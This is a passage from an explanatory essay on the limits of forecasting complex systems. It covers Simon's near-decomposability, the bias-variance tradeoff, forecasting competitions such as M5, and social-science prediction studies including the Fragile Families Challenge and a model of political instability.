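which links the pressure *p*, volume *V* and temperature *T* of *n* moles of gas through a constant *R*. Sornette and Osorio note that an office contains roughly 10²⁵ molecules, and that each one's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Yet if someone seals the office and heats it from 20°C to 30°C (from 293 to 303 kelvin), the pressure will rise by a factor of 303/293, or about 3.4 percent. This calculation requires no information about any individual molecule.

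The gas law works because pressure is the sum of an immense number of impacts, each too small to matter much. The sum of many small, separate discoveries was predictable for the same reason. But the law only gives the pressure for a stated temperature, and can't predict whether someone will turn on the heating or open a window.

The ideal gas law is an approximation. In a thin gas, the forces between molecules are so weak that physicists can treat each molecule as if it were alone. As the gas gets denser, these forces start to matter and the law becomes less accurate. The social scientist Herbert Simon, in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), used this progression to introduce a type of system whose parts are only partly independent.

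### Weak links and lead time

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the links within its subsystems are strong and the links between them are weak. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, the others affect it, but only through their aggregate behaviour.

*Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961), by Herbert Simon and the economist Albert Ando, gives the example of a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms are good insulators, but only thin partitions separate the cubicles within each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature within each room will even out within hours, but the rooms will take days to match one another. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to describe temperatures throughout the building.

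Some invented numbers show what this means for a forecast. Suppose room A has settled at 25°C and an equally large room B at 15°C, and that each hour the heat passing through the wall moves each room's temperature by 1 percent of the gap between them. The gap then shrinks by about 2 percent an hour, and both rooms approach 20°C. A forecaster who ignores room B and predicts that room A will stay at 25°C will be wrong after *t* hours by

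5 × (1 − e^(−0.02*t*)) degrees.

The forecast is off by 0.3 degrees after three hours, 1.9 after a day and nearly 5 after ten days. The forecaster can fix this by adding one variable, the average temperature of room B. Adding readings from each of room B's cubicles would improve the forecast almost no further.

For a nearly decomposable system, the best scope for a model depends on the lead time. A model of one subsystem is enough at short lead times, but at long lead times the forecaster needs a model of the whole system, which can be coarse.

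Simon thought many social systems have this structure. Most people in an organisation deal with only a few colleagues, and the price of a commodity depends mainly on a few other commodities and on totals such as the average price level. He made an exception for consumption, which has strong links to most of the economy. A model of one industry that leaves out household spending could therefore become inaccurate fairly quickly.

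In *Simon on complexity* (2013), another post on Understanding Society, Daniel Little objects that Simon's 1962 account left out non-linear causes, whose effects are out of proportion to their size. These causes make it harder to separate one subsystem's influence from another's. A small flow of heat in the building always has a small effect, but one driver braking lightly on a nearly jammed road can stop everyone. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling poses a different problem for Simon's account. Court rulings don't affect the federal deficit in most months, so the link looks weak in past data, but this single decision changed the deficit by a large amount.

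### Choosing a variable to forecast alone

To apply the coarse-graining condition to a variable, we can ask whether it will develop the same way in two situations where its value is the same but the details differ. An unemployment rate of 4.5 percent can mean that many people are out of work briefly or that fewer people are out of work for a long time. The difference may hardly affect next month's rate, but it could affect the rate two years from now, as could interest rates and government spending. Unemployment might therefore be a good candidate for narrow forecasting a month ahead but a poor one two years ahead.

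The best candidates for a narrow forecast are aggregate variables that sum many small contributions, have weak and steady links to whatever the forecaster leaves out, and change slowly compared with the lead time. A forecast of such a variable may still not be one that anyone needs. Israeli and Goldenfeld concluded that the choice of aggregate is partly subjective, because the system limits which aggregates work but often allows several, and the observer chooses among them according to interest.

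Nobody can check the condition for every possible starting point of a real system, but forecasters can estimate how far ahead a variable can be forecast on its own. They can compare a model of that variable with a broader model on out-of-sample data at each lead time. By the lead time at which the broader model becomes more accurate, the links to the rest of the system have begun to matter. They may matter even earlier, because estimating the effects of the extra variables adds error to the broader model's forecasts, which can hide the benefit of including them.

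## What extra detail does to a model's error

If a modeller leaves out a variable that matters, the forecasts will be systematically wrong. Including it means estimating its effect from limited data, and that estimate will be wrong too. Which choice makes the forecasts worse depends on the size of the effect and the amount of data, and statisticians can calculate this for simple models.

### Bias, variance and noise

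Suppose a forecaster wants to predict *y* = *f* + *ε*, where *f* depends on known conditions and *ε* is random noise with a mean of zero and a variance of *σ*². The forecaster fits a model to a sample of past data and gets a forecast *g*. A different sample would have given a slightly different *g*. If *ḡ* is the average forecast over all the samples that could have come up, the expected squared error is

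E(*y* − *g*)² = (*f* − *ḡ*)² + E(*g* − *ḡ*)² + *σ*².

The squared bias, (*f* − *ḡ*)², is the error that would remain after averaging the forecasts from infinitely many samples. The variance, E(*g* − *ḡ*)², measures how much the forecast varies from sample to sample. The noise, *σ*², is the same for every model. The cross terms are zero because *ε* and *g* − *ḡ* both average zero and are independent of each other.

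Let *f* be 10 and the noise variance 1. A simple model gives forecasts that average 9, with a standard deviation of 0.5 from sample to sample, so its expected squared error is 1 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.25. A detailed model is right on average, but its forecasts have a standard deviation of 1.5, so its expected squared error is 0 + 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. The simple model is more accurate even though it is wrong on average. With four times as much data, the variance of each model's forecasts falls to about a quarter of its earlier value. The expected squared error is then about 2.06 for the simple model and 1.56 for the detailed model, so the detailed model is more accurate.

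The last term, often called irreducible, is irreducible only for a given set of variables. For example, the Supreme Court's tariff ruling is noise in a budget model that leaves out courts, and including the court case could have reduced some of that noise.

### When an extra predictor pays

The same reasoning gives a rough rule for adding one predictor, *x*, to a regression, a model that forecasts *y* as a weighted sum of other variables. Let *x* have a mean of zero, a variance of *s*² and no correlation with the other predictors, and let a one-unit rise in *x* raise *y* by *β*.

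Without *x*, each forecast misses *βx*, which adds *β*²*s*² to the expected squared error. With *x*, the forecaster has to estimate *β* from *n* cases, and the variance of that estimate is about *σ*²/(*ns*²). Multiplying by the variance of *x* gives the added error in the forecast, *σ*²/*n*. Including *x* therefore helps if

*β*²*s*² > *σ*²/*n*.

If *β* is 0.2 and both variances are 1, the left side is 0.04, and including the predictor reduces the error only when there are more than about 25 cases. With 10 cases, including it adds 0.10 to the squared error and leaving it out adds 0.04. With 100 cases, including it adds only 0.01. So a forecaster with ten years of annual data may do better to leave out a variable that affects the outcome.

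Economic variables tend to move together, so a forecaster needs more cases before adding *x* helps. If *x* has a correlation of 0.8 with a predictor already in the model, that predictor partly substitutes for it, and omitting *x* adds only 0.04 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.0144 to the error. The threshold rises to about 70 cases. This assumes that the two variables keep moving together. If a new policy separates them, the narrower model loses its substitute for *x*, which past data would not have predicted. The rule also assumes that *β* stays the same, and Hayek doubted that relationships between two social variables do.

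### How uncertainty compounds

Many detailed models multiply uncertain quantities. A forecast of hospital admissions in an epidemic might multiply the population by the share who catch the disease and by the share of those cases that need a hospital bed. If the factors are independent, the variances of their logarithms add. With *n* factors that each have a log standard deviation of 0.3, the product has a log standard deviation of 0.3√*n*, and its 95 percent range extends by a factor of e^(1.96 × 0.3√*n*) in each direction.

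| Number of factors | Log standard deviation of the product | 95 percent range, either way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | a factor of 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 | a factor of 3.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | a factor of 5.8 |

With nine factors, a central estimate of 1,000 admissions is compatible with anything from about 170 to 5,800.

Extra detail reduces relative error when the parts are added rather than multiplied. If a total is the sum of nine equal and independent parts, each with a standard deviation of 30 percent, the standard deviation of the total is only 10 percent. A forecaster with good data on past admissions can also avoid the chain of factors by extrapolating admissions directly. Compounding is worst when nobody has observed the final quantity before, because the chain is then the only way to estimate it.

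### Effective dimensions

In *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022) studied models for which no data exist to check the output. They gave each uncertain parameter a probability distribution, ran the model many times, and traced the variance of the output to individual parameters and to interactions between them.

A small example shows what they measured. Suppose a model multiplies two independent parameters, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance of the output is 1.25² − 1 = 0.5625. Each parameter on its own accounts for 44 percent of that, and the other 11 percent arises only because the two interact. Puy and colleagues use two measures of effective dimension:

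- *k*ₜ is the number of parameters that account for more than 5 percent of the variance, counting their interactions. Here it is 2.
- *k*ₛ is the highest order of interaction needed to explain 99 percent of the variance. Single parameters explain only 89 percent here, so pairs are needed and *k*ₛ is 2. If the model added the two parameters instead, *k*ₛ would be 1.

To test whether models with higher effective dimensions generally produce more uncertain output, the team generated more than two million artificial models. Each combined parameters through a random selection of 13 kinds of curve, with interactions up to a randomly chosen order. The relative spread of the output tended to grow as parameters and high-order interactions increased together. Adding parameters without high-order interactions did not necessarily increase the spread. It still grew when the team added only interactions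 and kept the number of parameters at 15.

Puy and colleagues then turned to three kinds of real model. One follows radioactive material from a nuclear-waste repository into a surrounding buffer, then into the rock, and then to people and animals who drink from a contaminated well or stream. It has ten uncertain parameters, far fewer than a model of world society such as World3, which produced the scenarios in *The Limits to Growth*. Over the four stages, *k*ₜ rises from 1 to 2, 5 and 6, and uncertainty increases most between the buffer and the rock. Puy and colleagues conclude that regulators should limit the radioactivity leaving the buffer instead of the dose people eventually receive. Such a limit would be easier to verify, but the dose is what harms people, so regulators would still need some estimate of what happens in the rock to set the limit.

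The irrigation model estimates how much water farmers withdraw for a wheat crop. One step calculates how much water a reference crop loses to the air, for which there are about 50 equations. Two of the most popular can give results that differ by a factor of two or more. When the team randomized the choice between those two, the effective dimensions rose only slightly (*k*ₜ from 5 to 6 and *k*ₛ from 2 to 3 for the final output), but the output became much more uncertain than with either equation alone.

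Puy and colleagues also compared three models of COVID-19. The simplest tracks infection, recovery and waning immunity, the next adds vaccination, and the most detailed adds different vaccination strategies. *k*ₛ is 2 in the simplest model, 3 in the middle one, and at least 4 for several groups of people in the most detailed one. The most detailed model gave the most uncertain output, especially later in the simulated period. The outputs of the other two had almost the same spread, even though the middle model had higher effective dimensions. They suggest using the simplest model to project infections and the middle one to study vaccination.

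### Spread is not error

These results concern the spread of a model's output, not its distance from reality. A model that always returns 7 has no spread, even if the true value is far from 7. In terms of the error decomposition, Puy and colleagues measured something close to variance. They acknowledge that they could not measure bias, because they had no observations to compare the output with.

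Omitting an uncertain factor doesn't remove the uncertainty about it. Suppose a modeller takes the product of nine factors, fixes eight at their best estimates and lets only one vary. The 95 percent range shrinks from a factor of 5.8 to a factor of 1.8. But the eight fixed factors are as uncertain as before, so the true value will fall outside the narrower range about half the time. The same is true in the irrigation example, where Puy and colleagues warn that choosing one equation means overlooking an important source of uncertainty. The simplest epidemic model similarly assumes that there are no vaccinations, which may be reasonable in the first months of a new disease but is a bad assumption after a vaccine arrives.

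The study is better evidence against false precision than against detail. A modeller who adds a process should expect to report a wider range, and be suspicious if it doesn't widen. This is hard to check in very large models, because a model that takes days to run cannot be run thousands of times with different parameters. Some detail is also unnecessary. Puy and colleagues point out that the elaborate irrigation modules in many global water models behave much like a linear regression on the irrigated area.

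### Simple and complex methods compared

Whether detail makes forecasts more accurate is a question for out-of-sample tests. In the 1960s, economic and weather forecasters built models with as many as 50,000 equations in the belief that bigger models would predict better. Makridakis (1995), in *Forecasting accuracy and system complexity*, reviewed how this had turned out for business and economic data. Simple methods did at least as well as sophisticated ones. One of the most successful was exponential smoothing, which sets each new forecast to

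*F*ₜ₊₁ = *αX*ₜ + (1 − *α*)*F*ₜ,

where *X*ₜ is the latest observation and *F*ₜ was the forecast for it. If *α* is 0.3, the last forecast was 100 and the outcome was 110, the next forecast is 103.

Many versions of exponential smoothing are special cases of ARIMA, a more flexible family of models that forecast a series from its own past. ARIMA can therefore fit past data at least as well as these versions can, but its forecasts were less accurate on average. Across models, the correlation between fit and forecasting accuracy was about 0.2 for the first three periods ahead, so fit explained only 4 percent of the variation in accuracy. By the twelfth period the correlation was zero. Forecast ranges meant to contain 95 percent of outcomes missed 17 percent of them one period ahead and 26 percent six periods ahead.

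Sampling variance is only part of the explanation. Makridakis mainly blamed changes in the process behind the data, which sophisticated methods tend to assume is constant. They may mistake the rising half of a cycle for a lasting trend and extend it. But he thought sophisticated methods could find real structure in very long series, such as the ones with 1,000 to 34,000 observations in a competition at Santa Fe. In business, he wrote, 36 monthly observations counted as a long series.

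Twenty years later, *Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) collected 97 comparisons from 32 papers. In 81 of the comparisons, the simple method was more accurate or about as accurate. In the 25 papers that gave numbers, the complex methods' errors were 27 percent larger on average. In one case, forecasters predicted the television audience for sporting events from 34 past observations. A regression with one explanatory variable had errors 37 percent smaller than regressions with two or three. By the added-predictor rule, two useless variables should add only about 2/34, or 6 percent, of the noise variance to the squared error, so most of the gap must have another cause. The test covered only 12 events, so luck may have contributed.

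Green and Armstrong call a method complex if the people who use its forecasts can't understand it, and they explicitly exclude the number of variables from the definition. Their review therefore doesn't support narrow models over broader ones. When they asked colleagues for contrary evidence, most of the suggested studies equated complexity with the number of variables, and so did not count. They also describe their estimates as crude, because definitions of simplicity varied between studies.

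One of the best examples of a simple forecasting method uses many variables. Andreas Graefe took the 27 variables from nine established models of US presidential elections and gave them all equal weight. The resulting forecasts had errors 48 percent smaller than the typical original model's and 29 percent smaller than the best one's. There were only 17 elections from 1948 to 2012, too few for a regression to estimate 27 separate weights. Equal weights are slightly wrong, which adds bias, but they add no estimation variance because the forecaster doesn't have to estimate them. The added error in the added-predictor rule comes from estimating a variable's effect, so a forecaster who can set the effect in some other way can include many more variables.

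### Competitions since 2018

The winning methods in forecasting competitions, in which many teams forecast the same withheld data, have since become more complex. Theta, a simple statistical method, won the M3 competition, whose results appeared in 2000. In its successor, M4, machine-learning methods that treated each series separately still did poorly, according to the review *Forecasting* (2020), but the two best entries used machine learning to find patterns across many series.

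The M5 competition of 2020 favored complex models more clearly. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that 5,507 teams forecast sales at ten Walmart stores for 28 days, in 42,840 series ranging from single products in single stores to the total for all stores. The winning entry, by a South Korean undergraduate, averaged six machine-learning models for each series and had an error 22.4 percent below that of the best simple benchmark, a form of exponential smoothing. All of the top 50 entries learned from many series together. This fits the added-predictor rule, because if a price cut affects thousands of products in a similar way, a model can estimate the effect from all of them at once, which makes *n* very large.

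On average, the top 50 teams improved on the benchmark by 40 percent for total sales but by only 3 percent for individual products. Adding information about promotions and special events to one version of exponential smoothing reduced the error for total sales by 25.5 percent, but slightly increased it for individual products in individual stores, where random variation dominates.

Only 7.5 percent of teams beat the benchmark. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, adds that the winner had a smaller squared error than the benchmark on just 58.5 percent of the series. The competition's score gave more weight to products that brought in more money, so the winner could do well overall without being much better on most products. But Walmart runs few promotions, which makes its sales easier to extrapolate, so Kolassa expects methods that model causes to have a larger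 advantage at other retailers.

He also doubts that the extra accuracy is always useful. Shops at a European retailer could order single units of only 168 of its 929 products, and the most common pack held 12. If a shop has no stock and can only order packs of eight, it will order one pack whether the forecast is four or six. The next competition, M6, tested the link between accuracy and decisions by asking teams to forecast the relative returns of 100 stocks and funds and to invest in them. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) reports that only 23 percent of teams beat the forecasting benchmark, and that there was no clear connection between good forecasts and good investment decisions.

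Developers train some newer models once on a large collection of series from many fields, and users then apply them to series outside that collection. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) compares eight of these models with four classical methods. In one of its tests, seven of the eight beat every classical method at 7 steps ahead, but at 72 steps ARIMA and a simple moving average each beat four of the newer models. Benchmarks can also overstate these models' accuracy, because the training data may include the test series or closely related ones, such as another sensor's record of the same weather. As *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) points out, only data recorded after a model's release are certain to be absent from its training data.

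### An experiment with microbes

Most of these competitions test methods on data series such as sales and prices, where nobody controls the system. Ecologists can build a small complex system and measure nearly all of it. Daugaard, Munch and colleagues (*Forecasting in the face of ecological complexity*, 2022) kept communities of algae, bacteria and other microbes in 18 bottles for five months, with half the bottles at a constant temperature and half at a fluctuating one. They sampled the bottles three times a week, fitted their models to the first two thirds of the data, and forecast the abundance of eight species or groups about two days ahead in the remaining third. The forecasts used between one and 13 variables, such as the abundance of other species and the level of oxygen.

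The median error fell for all eight targets as the number of predictors rose. The team had expected isolated species to be the easiest to forecast, but species with many interactions were easier, perhaps because each interaction was weak and the species depended more on the state of the whole community than on any one neighbour. Coarse-graining helps for a related reason. In the simulations in *Intraseasonal predictability of natural phytoplankton population dynamics*, groups of interacting species were more predictable than single ones.

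This is evidence that more variables can improve forecasts, but it has limits. About 90 percent of the best models used only two to four predictors, and adding more either didn't help or made them worse. The median improved partly because the team tried many combinations of variables, and a larger combination is more likely to contain the few that matter. The forecasting method also made many small forecasts from three measurements each and averaged the best of them, never fitting all 13 variables at once. Averaging keeps the variance down, much as it did for the M5 winner.

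The small models also did well partly because they were chosen in hindsight. Daugaard and colleagues identified the best models by their errors on the test data, and chose the smallest when several were within 1 percent of the lowest error. A forecaster would have to pick the right two to four variables beforehand, and could not simply pick those with the strongest effects, which for most species were not the best predictors. Someone new to such a system would do better to measure many variables at first, and drop some only after a smaller model has predicted new data equally well.

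## How well narrow predictions do in social science

Social scientists have less control over people than ecologists have over a bottle of algae, but they often have far more data. They can test whether narrowing a forecast is enough to make it accurate by trying to predict a single well-measured outcome from everything they know.

### Luck and the size of Twitter cascades

When someone posts a link on Twitter (now X), some of their followers may repost it, then some of those people's followers, and so on. The number of reposts is a very narrow target that a computer can count exactly. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues tried to predict this number from information available before the first post. Their data covered 852 million posts by about 51 million users in February 2015. They fitted their models to the first three weeks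 and tested them on the last week.

They treated a post's success, *s*, as the sum of two parts:

*s* = *f*(*q*) + *ε*.

Here *q* stands for everything stable about the post and its author, such as the appeal of the content. Martin and colleagues call it "skill", which is not the same as a forecast's skill. The other part, *ε*, is luck, which averages zero and is unrelated to *q*. Someone who knew *q* and *f* perfectly would still miss *ε*, so even the best possible forecast leaves a share of the variance unexplained:

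*F* = E[Var(*s* | *q*)] ÷ Var(*s*) = 1 − *R*².

*R*² is the skill formula with squared error as the score and the average outcome as the baseline. If cascade sizes have a variance of 100 overall and 40 among posts of equal quality, *F* is 0.4, so no forecast can have an *R*² above 0.6.

The best model had an *R*² of 0.48, so it explained less than half of the variance. Models that used only the content of a post had an *R*² well below 0.05. The average number of reposts the post's author had received in the past predicted almost as well on its own as all the variables together.

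A score like this could mean that the researchers lacked information or that luck matters a lot. To study luck separately, Martin and colleagues simulated cascades in an artificial network of seven million users. They ran the same post from the same author 1,000 times, which is impossible on the real Twitter, and measured how much the results differed. When all posts were equally contagious and the forecaster knew everything except luck, the highest possible *R*² was about 0.93. When contagiousness varied by 15 percent between posts, the maximum fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew exactly how contagious each post was. This is probably because more contagious posts cause larger cascades, whose sizes are harder to predict.

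Small errors in the forecaster's knowledge also lowered the limit on how accurate predictions could be. In one set of simulations, *R*² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the typical error in the estimate of contagiousness rose from 20 to 30 percent.

The results from the artificial network show that a forecaster can know all the starting conditions and still make large errors. Researchers needed a model of the whole network to learn this about forecasts of a single number. The artificial network is much simpler than Twitter, though, so the results don't establish that 0.48 is close to the real limit.

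### Easier questions that look similar

Martin and colleagues considered only forecasts made before a cascade starts. Many studies with better scores look at how the cascade begins and then predict the rest, which is called "peeking". Peeking works because things that are popular early tend to attract more attention. For example, a film's opening weekend is a good guide to its total earnings. A studio can use it to adjust its advertising, but it comes too late to help decide which film to make.

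Researchers can also make the task easier by predicting only whether a cascade will pass some threshold. Fewer than 3 percent of the cascades reached ten or more reposters, so someone who always predicts fewer than ten will be right more than 97 percent of the time. Martin and colleagues criticize a study that claimed "high accuracy" on a task of this kind, predicting viral tweets, because a naive baseline also did extremely well.

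Averages are easier to predict than individual outcomes. In one Twitter study, the model explained only about 34 percent of the variance in the size of individual cascades, but its predictions matched the actual sizes almost perfectly on average.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families study has followed thousands of children born in large US cities around 2000. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, used it for a competition. They gave researchers 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The researchers had to predict six outcomes at age 15:

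- the child's grade point average (GPA)
- the child's "grit", or perseverance
- whether the family had been evicted
- the household's material hardship, such as being unable to afford food
- whether the main caregiver had lost a job
- whether the caregiver had taken part in job training

Participants could see the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers used the other half for testing. The task was easier than forecasting the future, because participants could learn from the outcomes of other children who had already turned 15.

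The 160 teams that submitted valid entries used a wide range of methods, so the results don't depend on one researcher's ability. None of the teams predicted the outcomes accurately, and their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. The best *R*² was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for GPA and 0.03 for job loss, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). With an *R*² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11 percent smaller than it would be if one predicted the average for everyone, since √0.8 is about 0.89.

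Salganik and colleagues compared the entries with a regression on four variables chosen by an expert. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine. The regression did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many others. One possible reason, based on the added-predictor rule, is that about 2,100 training families are far too few to estimate thousands of separate effects.

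Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used data from the same study to predict 484 outcomes, in case the original six were unrepresentative. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median *R*² was 0.03, and for 31 percent of the outcomes the selected models did no better than predicting the average. The median gain in *R*² over a regression on a single variable was 0.01.

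Some outcomes were much more predictable. The highest *R*² was 0.63, for whether the caregiver was married to the child's other biological parent. It was 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. A regression on just the child's sex and height percentile at age nine predicted height equally well. These variables mostly change slowly or in a regular way, as did the aggregates that were good candidates for narrow forecasts.

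### Why life outcomes resist prediction

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed (*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, 2023). They deliberately included many children whose grades were much better or worse than the best model had predicted. One boy, whom they call Charles, had a predicted GPA of 3.15 and an actual GPA of 1.75. He attended school online, and during the term the survey covered he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother then made him work upstairs, and his grades recovered.

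Lundberg and colleagues divide prediction error into two parts. Irreducible error comes from differences between people who look identical in the data, such as Charles and a similar boy who stayed upstairs. Learning error is the gap between a model's prediction and the true average for such people, and it combines the bias and variance discussed earlier. Learning error is hard to avoid with this many variables. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only pairwise interactions, a model would have to estimate 500,500 effects.

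The interviews revealed no small set of missing variables that would have greatly improved the predictions. They revealed many events and relationships that seemed important to one child, such as a father's death or a helpful neighbour. These stories are easy to overinterpret, because people can usually find an explanation once they know the outcome. Some children who lose a parent continue to do well at school, so knowing about the death might not have improved the predictions much on average.

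Irreducible error, like the noise term earlier, is irreducible only for a given set of variables, so *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) objects to calling any outcome unpredictable. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of variables can matter. In this study, 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch adults would have a child between 2021 and 2023. The two datasets were a survey with known outcomes for only 1,382 people and government registers covering about six million.

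Sivak and colleagues scored the predictions with *F*1, which combines precision (the share of predicted parents who did have a child) and recall (the share of actual parents whom the model identified):

*F*1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The best survey model had a precision of 91 percent and a recall of 66 percent, for an *F*1 of 0.76. The best register model scored 0.59. Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high *F*1 easier to reach, but the register model also had larger squared errors when both models predicted the same people. A transformer and a large language model, both trained on the registers, did slightly worse than a more traditional method based on decision trees.

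The survey's main advantage was that it asked people whether and when they intended to have children. Predictions based on their answers alone had an *F*1 of 0.64, compared with 0.25 for a model using age, education and a few other demographic variables. Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge applies here, because people know things about their own plans that aren't in government records.

Sivak and colleagues also simulated the chance involved in conception, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure. If nothing else were uncertain, the best possible *F*1 for the survey would be between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births result from contraceptive failure. Biological chance explains only part of the error. Better data might reduce the rest, but some of it probably comes from other chance events, such as unexpected separations. Adding more people to the training data would not help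 much, because the register model improved very little beyond about 100,000 cases.

### Four predictors of political instability

A narrow model did much better at identifying countries at risk of political instability. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010), in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, tried to predict, two years ahead, the start of a civil war, the collapse of a democracy or state, or a mass killing by a government. They worked for the Political Instability Task Force, which the CIA funded. After testing many variables, they kept four:

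- the type of political regime
- infant mortality
- whether at least four neighbouring countries had armed conflicts
- whether the state discriminated against a minority

Regime type was the most important factor. Other things being equal, the odds of instability were more than 30 times higher in partial democracies with polarised, winner-take-all politics than in full autocracies.

Goldstone and colleagues compared 117 onsets of instability with 351 cases from the same regions and years in which countries stayed stable. The model classified about 80 percent of the onsets and 82 percent of the stable cases correctly. But a quarter of the cases in this sample were onsets, whereas in the full data instability began in only 1.9 percent of country-years (one country observed for one year). If the model were equally accurate for 1,000 ordinary country-years, the results would be roughly:

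| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instability begins | 15 | 4 | 19 |
| Country stays stable | 179 | 802 | 981 |

Only about 8 percent of the warnings would be correct. Someone who always predicted stability would be right 98 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the model, but would never identify a country at risk. The warnings are still informative, because countries without a warning have a risk of only about 0.5 percent. Under the cost rule for evacuations, an 8 percent risk justifies a precaution that costs less than 8 percent of the loss it would prevent. That might be enough for more diplomatic attention but not for closing an embassy.

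A stricter threshold reduces false alarms. In the tenth of the sample that the model ranked riskiest, 87 percent of cases were onsets. Adjusting for how rare onsets really are lowers this to about 28 percent, still much better than 8 percent. But this group contained only about 41 of the 117 onsets, so a forecaster who warned only of such cases would miss about two thirds of the onsets.

Some of the model's accuracy might also have come from violence that had already begun. The political scientist James Vreeland pointed out that the measure of polarised politics partly reflects low-level violence, which could be the start of the conflict the model is supposed to predict. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding direct measures of protest and violence to the model. The estimated effect of regime type barely changed, which is fairly good evidence that the effect did not just reflect violence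 already under way.

The model's accuracy has not lasted. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, found that its predictive power peaked in 1995–2004, the decade Goldstone and colleagues had used for their out-of-sample test. It did relatively poorly in later years, only partly because of the Arab uprisings, which began in autocracies. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems with models of armed conflict and nonviolent uprisings, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time. This fits Hayek's warning that a relationship between two variables may hold only while the others stay the same. The model's decline also shows that even a proper out-of-sample test can be misleading if it covers only one period.

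Researchers have continued to look for small models, and Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021) proposed two minimal ones, for forecasts one and two years ahead. GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, recommends comparing the task force's model with the judgement of country analysts, because the two tend to make different mistakes. The model slightly overpredicts instability in regimes between autocracy and democracy, while analysts tend to overpredict stability because they focus on problems their countries have had before.

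### Forecasting tournaments

Gradual changes in whole societies may be easier to predict than individual lives or civil wars. The Forecasting Collaborative, a large group of social scientists, tested forecasts of such changes in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023). Teams received past data and forecast a year of monthly values for measures such as life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias. The first tournament had 86 teams. The second, six months later, had 120 and let earlier participants update their forecasts.

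On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple baselines such as the historical average or a straight-line trend. They also did no better than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams tended to do better if they had expertise in the topic, included several disciplines, used simpler models and relied on past data. The forecasts covered the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, which was unusually hard to predict, but this was also true for the baselines.

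The psychologist Philip Tetlock eventually found more evidence of forecasting ability. His earlier book, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), covered years of political and economic forecasts by 284 experts, who generally did worse than simple statistical extrapolation. Their accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock's Good Judgment Project took part in a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for questions such as whether a particular leader would lose office by a certain date. Most questions had an answer within a year. Each year, the project named the best 2 percent of its forecasters superforecasters. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than the other volunteers were 100 days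 ahead. According to slides by the consultancy Parus Analytics, their advantage lasted for several years. If it had been only luck, it should have disappeared on new questions.

The tournament's scores measured more than the ability to see far ahead. Forecasters could update their probabilities until a question closed, and the organisers averaged the Brier scores over all the days it was open. Suppose a question is open for 100 days and the event happens. Someone who says 50 percent for 60 days, and 95 percent for the other 40 after reading some news, will score

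(60 × 0.25 + 40 × 0.0025) ÷ 100 ≈ 0.15.

Someone who says 50 percent throughout will get a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who knows no more at the start but updates on the news can score better. That ability is useful to an intelligence agency, but it is closer to watching the outcome emerge than to predicting a cascade before the first post.

Parus Analytics also says that the superforecasters and the task force's instability model were similarly accurate. This comparison is weak because their forecasts mostly addressed different questions at different lead times.

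### Choosing questions that can be scored

Predictions about a narrow question can be scored clearly. The scores may show that little can be predicted, but that is still worth knowing. Researchers had used the Fragile Families data in more than 750 published articles before the challenge, yet Salganik told Maffeo and Rudin in an interview that the low scores had surprised him. A loose description of how disadvantage affects children could have seemed convincing for much longer, because nobody would have had to compare it with particular children's outcomes.

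A drawback of narrow forecasts is that people may choose questions because they can score them. Tournament organisers need questions that will resolve soon, have an indisputable answer and are neither too easy nor impossible to forecast. They can ask whether a government will fall by 31 December more easily than whether a country's politics is becoming more dangerous. Asking several related questions can cover some of what a single question leaves out. Accurate forecasts on the questions they ask are only weak evidence that forecasts would be accurate on the questions they avoid, especially those that look further into the future.

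Even a precise measure may not capture what a decision-maker wants to know. Salganik made this point about the challenge's outcomes, whose definitions came from the academic literature. The survey recorded Charles's one bad term, but his school would probably have cared more about whether he was in lasting trouble. The main instability model similarly treats a coup and a civil war as the same kind of event, although a government preparing for refugees would need to know which to expect.

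Measurability also affected which outcomes Cantrell and colleagues studied. They kept 484 and excluded 1,175 other variables, including several hundred from questions that some participants could skip depending on their earlier answers. This made the remaining outcomes easier to compare, but it left little evidence about experiences that only some families were asked about.

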